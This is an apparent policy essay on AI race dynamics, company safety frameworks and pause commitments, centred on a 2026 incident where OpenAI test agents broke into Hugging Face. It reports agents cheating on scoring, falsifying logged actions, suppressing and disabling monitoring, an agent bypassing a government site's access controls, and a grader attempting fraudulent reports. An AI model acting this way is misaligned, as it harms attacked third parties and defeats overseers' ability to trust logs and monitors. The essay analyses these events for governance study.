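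OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have helped. They read its models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons, and flagged suspicious plans. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the June version might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its commercial ChatGPT models can cut the tendency to attack computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold.

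The other gap was in the chain of command. In June and July, the people who saw the warning signs were often not the ones deciding whether to continue, and the company had no working procedure to connect them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

The company's first public account was also more flattering than its second. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention that staff had found an administrator-level compromise in that environment on July 5. The claim of internal discovery was true of the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and announced the attack.

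### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, to look into the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They could already produce the answers by cheating, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that the cheating would pass. In its July statement, OpenAI had described the aim as getting the test solutions.

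The agents were trying to deceive the people and software that would check their work. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had falsified some of their own logged actions, though always on a small scale. A company that relies on such logs to decide whether a model is safe has to allow for false entries.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 full records of agents' reasoning and actions, which were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where METR's report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging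 companies from inviting outsiders in.

The limits on the review's scope matter most for a study of competitive pressure. The review left out the incidents during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR did not see the company's report before publication or check its claims. The researchers could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let the test continue on June 27. The only source on that decision is OpenAI's account, which reports the advice but gives no reason for it.

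### Nineteen cases and a late notice

After the break-in, OpenAI searched its older records for similar behaviour and set up a public page for what it found. In September it published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 the page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

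One model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI's automated grader, a model that scores other models' work, marked some of its responses as correct. Another model paid for something on June 26 with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, and OpenAI discovered this in September. On October 6, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports. OpenAI rated some of these cases critical. Graders help determine which behaviour training reinforces, so a grader that misses cheating can teach a model to cheat.

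People outside the company also had to wait for information. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

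A company can report late because it does not yet know what its systems have done or because it is withholding the information. OpenAI's dates show that much of its delay came from not knowing. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each company knows its own position, but restraint fails if rivals take too long to notice that one has sped up. OpenAI, however, took months to learn what some of its own models had done, so a regulator or competitor relying on its reports could not have known sooner.

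OpenAI then extended its monitoring in August, when it began to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its next model, Astra, the rule also covered every other use of the model with tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

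That puts OpenAI at a disadvantage to any rival that skips the monitoring. The rule limits speed somewhat and took effect within weeks, much faster than any law, but it binds only OpenAI, which can change it. It also did not end the problem. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

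### California's lawsuit

State governments had started questioning OpenAI in August. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened its own investigation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16.

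The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. It relies on the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and no court has yet examined either.

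Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards published since July, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

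The fines alone might not deter anyone. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate of roughly $40 billion a year that ThePrint reported for the summer. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the alleged practices.

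The most important request is for a court order requiring OpenAI to end those practices. An order that set conditions for testing could slow the company down, and breaking it would put OpenAI in contempt of court. It would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta, although their lawyers would presumably read it closely. The fraud claim depends on the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did, so a company that promises less is harder to sue for fraud. The nuisance claim does not have this weakness because it concerns the danger itself.

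### Did competition cause the failures?

In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. David Robinson, who led work on safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, made a similar complaint. But the evidence that OpenAI made mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that competition caused them.

The evidence that competition rushed OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025 comes from people who worked on the tests. The Post's sources said a launch date shaped the testing, and the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI hurried because of its rivals. Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but they were in a position to know. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, which is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it.

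The documents on July 2026 show the ignored alert, the quick restart, the missing monitors and the late disclosures, mostly in OpenAI's own words. They do not mention a rival or a deadline. The prototype that led the attack was never going to be a product, and the test was meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards its models needed. A simpler explanation than competitive pressure is that on-call staff saw something unfamiliar, did not grasp how serious it was, and had no rule requiring them to stop.

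Competition could still have mattered earlier, when OpenAI decided how much to spend on monitoring and how tightly to seal its test environments. The company said in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that the looser ones had allowed faster research. This is good evidence of a trade-off between speed and safety, but weaker evidence that rivals influenced OpenAI's decisions, since a company with no competitors might also be in a hurry.

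Anthropic and Meta both said after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's models had been given internet access by accident. OpenAI treats these incidents as a sign that the problem is technically hard for everyone, but the companies are all in the same race, and that shared pressure would also produce this pattern.

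Internal messages would be better evidence. If someone proposed stopping the test on June 27 and a manager refused because of the schedule, that would strongly support Bonta's explanation. If nobody thought it worth raising, the failure would look more like the result of poor training and unclear authority. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the California case may make some of them public.

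### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI has also slowed down when its main rival did not. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it delayed the model's release. It voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). ThePrint reported that Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue, with more than $65 billion.

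In terms of the example of two companies competing for a prize of 100, OpenAI had switched to being careful while its rival stayed fast. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always give in to competitive pressure. But the pause was partial and came after a public scandal, when state governments were already making demands. Astra was OpenAI's flagship by mid-October, so the delay lasted about ten weeks at most.

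The pause cannot be credited to conscience alone, because competition for staff may also have encouraged it. Several senior safety people had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended the pace of testing in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Amodei's race to the top relies on the same pressure, which here acted on a company whose reputation for safety had suffered.

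The decision on a stock market listing is more ambiguous. In an interview Fortune published on September 12, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The same day, he publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and OpenAI has since proposed shared limits. Putting off a sale of shares has a cost, and Altman could have given a blander reason for it.

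Altman also had commercial reasons to wait. Before the September interview, he had told employees to expect a listing "within the next year" and said OpenAI had filed its prospectus only to keep the option of listing sooner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's growth looked stronger and that OpenAI was still burning cash, so an early listing could have meant a lower valuation. But Altman had already told staff that progress on self-improving AI might be a reason to stay private, so the safety argument was not entirely new in September.

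Delaying a listing makes a costly pause easier to defend, because executives do not yet face a daily share price and quarterly results. The delay does not slow research by itself, however, and a company that is burning cash still has to raise money from private investors, who also want growth.

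## Written principles against racing, from Asilomar to Dumfries House

In 2017, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on a principle against cutting corners on safety. OpenAI's Charter followed in 2018, long before the company rushed the tests on GPT-4o or lost track of its agents. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to succeed in building AGI. In December 2026, several AI companies backed ten principles at a reception in Buckingham Palace. All three texts are short, and how much each can do depends on a few words.

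### One sentence from Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the Asilomar conference in January 2017. The organisers compiled draft principles from earlier reports on AI, and the attendees kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Thousands of people later signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

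The fifth principle, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." "Teams" could mean research groups, companies or whole countries. "Actively cooperate" sets no minimum, so a joint workshop might count. "Safety standards" assumes that standards exist, and in 2017 there were hardly any for advanced AI. The principle also doesn't limit how fast a team can go, provided it cuts no corners on safety standards.

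That August, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected researchers' reactions for the institute. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be "quite difficult to police" except by people accepting it, and that much would depend on who else was in the field. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy, a concern that Fudenberg and Koh later modeled formally. Patrick Lin, also a philosopher, thought that cooperation first required a shared research culture, which AI lacked because its researchers came from so many fields.

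The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene argued that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you. This is close to the hazard externality, but it leaves out the motive Amodei gives, the belief that a less careful rival will build the system anyway. Someone who believes that can endorse Race Avoidance in good faith and keep racing. Conn quotes Musk saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that races will crush them if they don't. Musk signed the principles and founded xAI six years later.

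John Havens of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was more hopeful. Havens told Conn that companies that take time over safety standards would find ways to build trust and make better products, an idea much like Amodei's race to the top. Conn ended by asking how companies can check one another's work without giving away trade secrets, which the principle leaves open.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

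The Charter is more concrete because it commits OpenAI to a specific action under a stated condition. OpenAI writes that it is worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

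The rival must therefore share the right values, take safety seriously, and be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI judges whether it meets these conditions. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and well-informed people disagree by years about when anyone will build that. OpenAI could keep competing if it doubted just one of the conditions, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to think its rivals careless.

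The clause also covers only some races. It restrains no one while OpenAI leads. In the more dangerous case, where a reckless company leads, OpenAI remains free to compete with it.

Within those limits, the idea is good. Close races are dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and if the runner-up steps aside, the leader no longer needs to hurry. A believable promise would also give rivals a reason to be careful, since OpenAI would help only a careful leader. But it would give them a reason to get close to AGI quickly, too.

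OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when its board approached Anthropic about a merger just after dismissing Altman, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined. The approach arose from a leadership crisis, not from a finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

The clause still stood in November 2025, when Felstead (2025) quoted it as a current commitment in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Felstead also points out that the leading AI companies are private businesses valued in the billions, with an incentive to beat their competitors. The Charter accepts that someone else's work could fulfill the company's mission, but investors who paid for a share of OpenAI's profits might not count that as success. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because of its own model's abilities, not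 a rival's lead.

### Ten principles from Dumfries House

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, shortly after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported that about 30 people were expected, and around 60 came, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks with the participants and published the result on December 4.

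The negotiators did not agree on pace. At the September meeting Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that safe deployment was each company's responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Days later he said in an interview that laboratories unable to make their models safe should be shut down. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so a general slowdown would probably reduce its sales. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" over the text, but the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed a limit on speed that the others rejected.

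Reports disagree on whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker and Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* both report that no company signed a formal document. The publisher's statement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), mentions "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon but lists no signatories, so probably nobody signed. Royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the reception. The reports do not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer among the participants.

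The first of the ten principles calls AI "an essential engine of human progress", and the second says that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the other eight headings, which cover service to people and the environment, accountable power, human responsibility where stakes are highest, the physical world, safe and honest design, fair sharing, work and education, and none of the headings mentions speed.

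Some of the text beneath the headings comes closer to addressing racing. According to Eastern Eye, it calls for rigorous testing before deployment, and the Ditchley Foundation said investment in safety would have to increase as the technology advances. Both would take time and money, but a company could do more testing and still try to be first. In Gan's model, compulsory safety work achieved much less without a common rule on speed.

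The speakers at the palace went further than the headings. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, told guests that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right". Either statement would have addressed racing if it had been written as a principle, but remarks at a reception don't commit anyone to act.

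The liability clause bears most directly on the incentive to race. It reads, "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). If a court or legislature made companies pay for such harms, they would bear some of the risk they now impose on others. How much they bore would depend on the meaning of "proportionate" and "foreseeable", and California's suit against OpenAI already raises the question of what a developer can foresee.

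Put to the four questions, the three texts come out much alike:

| | Race Avoidance (2017) | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Dumfries House (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it limit speed? | No | Only OpenAI's, and only if a careful rival is close to AGI first | No limit in the headings; calls for prudence and testing |
| Does it bind rivals? | No | No | No |
| Can outsiders check it? | No agreed standard to check against | They could see OpenAI step aside, but not how it judged its rivals | No monitoring body and no duty to report |
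| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation, and possibly staff | Reputation |

### What makes rivals cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who worked with OpenAI, asked what would have to change for promises like these to hold. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they treat cutting corners as a collective action problem, like the one facing the two companies that compete for a prize of 100. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another to cooperate; they all gain a good deal if they do; a developer that cooperates while its rival defects loses little (low exposure); a developer that defects against a cooperative rival gains little; and everyone suffers if everyone defects.

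The two-company example shows how these conditions work together. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. If A is careful too, it can expect 50p + 9(1 − p). If A goes fast, it can expect 81p + 40(1 − p). Going fast is better by 31 whatever p is, so even complete trust in B would not make A careful. Trust starts to matter only once the payoffs change:

| Change, each added to the ones above | How sure A must be that B will be careful |
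|---|---|
| None | No level is enough |
| Speeding past a careful rival pays 45 instead of 81 | 86% |
| Being careful while the rival speeds pays 30 instead of 9 | 67% |
| Both being careful pays 60 each instead of 50 | 40% |

A penalty for moving too fast could bring about the first change. Companies might achieve the second by sharing some research, so that one that holds back does not fall hopelessly behind. Pooling the cost of safety work would help with the third.

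This also explains which kinds of cooperation come easily. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour, an exercise in which a company loses little if its rival puts in less effort. Felstead lists other forms of cooperation, including reporting incidents to one another, sharing computing power and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. A pause is far riskier for a company, because a rival could secretly keep training and get ahead. Companies may also hold back for fear of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Anthropic asked for official guidance on this in 2024.

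To improve the odds, Askell and colleagues recommended that developers correct false beliefs about how hostile the competition is, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward high safety standards. A written principle can help correct those false beliefs, since a company that hears its rivals endorse caution may raise its estimate of p. It does not change the payoffs by itself, so it is most likely to help in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company would slow down if it expected the other to.

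### Do principles do anything?

Sceptics can point out that the principles don't require anyone to act. No event triggers Race Avoidance or the Dumfries House Principles, and no body decides whether a company has complied. The companies also helped write the Dumfries text, and people tend not to draft rules that would hurt them. Stuart Russell, who welcomed the principles, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens, Thesis9 reports. One risk is that governments accept such pledges in place of rules.

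The record since 2017 supports the sceptics. Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all signed a principle against corner cutting, and the companies they worked for or founded became some of the main competitors in the race. But this does not prove the principle had no effect, because nobody knows how the race would have gone without it.

The best argument for principles is that journalists, regulators and employees can use them to compare what a company endorsed with what it did. California's lawsuit shows that a mismatch can have legal consequences. For this to work, a promise needs to be specific. If no company signed the Dumfries text, a company's lawyers could say that it had welcomed the principles but never promised to follow them. OpenAI's Charter uses the words "we commit", which makes it easier to hold against the company, but its conditions are so loose that a breach would be hard to prove.

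Principles also give people at competing companies, and in different countries, the same words for a problem. If Lin's argument about culture is right, this shared language should come first and cooperation later. Shared language may partly explain why employees of rival companies could all sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but alarm at what they saw at work could also be enough to explain it.

There is better evidence that general statements can lead to more exact ones. Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the follow-up in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set (FE News, *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*). The frameworks defined what would trigger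 the promises, and OpenAI cited such a framework when it delayed Astra.

The British government hopes to follow the Dumfries House Principles with a global agreement on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, to ratify it in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. According to Freedom Bunker, the principles already call for international agreement on "red lines" for bioweapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. A treaty that adopted only those red lines would forbid some dangerous capabilities but leave companies free to race to develop others.

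## Company promises to pause, and their exceptions

Safety frameworks are meant to supply the trigger that the Asilomar and Dumfries House principles lack. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and a test estimates whether the model can do it. If it can, the company has promised not to train or release the model without the safeguard named in the framework. This is called an if-then commitment.

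Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If the scores are high or unclear, the company can order slower studies, including laboratory trials. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. An internal advisory group judges whether the protection is good enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

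These commitments appeal to people who disagree about the risk, because someone who doubts that AI will ever help make a weapon gives up nothing by promising to stop if it does. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that companies should publish rough versions early and revise them often, because mature risk management could take decades to develop. The drawback of frequent revision is that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is learning from experience or making room for its next launch.

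### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the system required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to comply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

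Even then, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 revision made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

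The policy's first real tests came in 2025. According to Bloomberg, a late test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the possibility that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and staff had to work out quickly whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released the model that February with its existing ASL-2 safeguards. According to its safety report, the model had given people some help in trials, but all their plans contained critical errors. The report also put a substantial probability on the next model needing ASL-3. The policy forced the company to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold before launching, though staff still had to work to a deadline.

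Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, after making the standard somewhat easier to meet. On March 31 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic accepted it just before the rule would have applied.

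An earlier example of the same habit appears in Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance, which the company includes in its public record of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders know about these lapses only because the company reported them. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six so teams would not have to rush.

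The policy also did some good. Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with version 3.0. The old version opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

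Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its tests were much less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act. The third was that one company might not be able to put in place the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

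The timing suggests the first reason was becoming urgent. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that it was getting harder to rule out a model crossing that threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic changed the structure because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic gave up the commitment because it expected to face this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

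Two commitments to delay remain, both concerning "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut safety work is greatest.

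A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second test, Anthropic looks for progress at twice the pace. If effective computing power would grow ninefold in a year without AI's help (threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms), then at twice the pace it would grow 81-fold, or two years' progress in one.

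In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level. This could soon matter, because in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That does not necessarily mean progress is twice as fast as its historical pace, so Anthropic could accept METR's finding and still conclude that it had not met the threshold.

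The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The 2024 exception weakens this complaint a little, because Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. But that exception allowed Anthropic to lower a requirement in an announced emergency, whereas the rewrite removed it in advance.

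Anthropic did add some duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company met a goal to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. These are real goals, but Anthropic sets them, can change them and judges whether it has met them.

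The company can still choose to stop when its policy does not require it, and says it would strongly consider doing so. It delayed training its next model in November 2026, though no clause required it to. In its roadmap, it also promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

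### The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework retains a firmer promise to halt development of any model that reaches its top level, "Critical". But since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

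Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this clause, although its conditions make it narrower than the phrase "may adjust our requirements" suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a different problem, which is that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Without a precise requirement, it is hard to show that the company has lowered it.

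The promise to halt was tested by Astra, a model that OpenAI had suspected since early August was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1, 2026. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Meanwhile, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met newly tightened security standards, but a significant number of other workloads stayed paused.

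Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the text. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard, and OpenAI was writing that standard while the model was on hold. Still, the work caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, so the promise constrained the company somewhat.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company runs tests designed to warn it before a model reaches one, in time to prepare a response. Since February 2025 the company has stated that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Google DeepMind can therefore invoke its exception because rivals have not made similar commitments, whereas OpenAI's exception applies after a rival has done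 something dangerous.

| Policy | When the company must hold back | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Required safeguards are missing | Anthropic might lower the requirement |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Its model is highly capable and it is well ahead, or all such rivals are demonstrably safe | No duty to delay in a close race |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Before release at High, during development at Critical | OpenAI may lower the requirement on three conditions |
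| Google DeepMind, since February 2025 | Safeguards for a critical capability are missing | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on other developers |

### How the exception can lower every standard

Suppose companies A and B each sell a model that could help with a cyberattack. A's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and B's block 90%. Attackers try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Company C then enters the market with safeguards that block only 50%.

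| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Dangerous requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C enters | 95% | 90% | – | 10% |
| C releases its model | 95% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B use their exceptions | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| C improves its safeguards | 60% | 55% | 90% | 45% |

In the third row, A and B have satisfied all of OpenAI's conditions, assuming they announced the change. Both are still more protective than C, and overall risk has not risen, because the attackers were already using C. But when C improves, attackers move to B, and 45% of dangerous requests succeed. Only 10% would succeed if A and B had kept their original safeguards. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for restoring the old level, and the first company to restore it would bear the cost and annoy its customers while the other held back.

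The example assumes that attackers can switch freely between models. If some of them cannot use C, the risk rises as soon as A and B relax their safeguards, and OpenAI's first condition should forbid the change. The argument for an exception is weaker still when the danger comes from the model itself. No customer had to choose the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and another company's careless model would have added to the danger from those agents without replacing it. An exception that makes sense for misuse could therefore do harm if a company used it to relax the monitoring of its own agents.

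### The case against pausing alone

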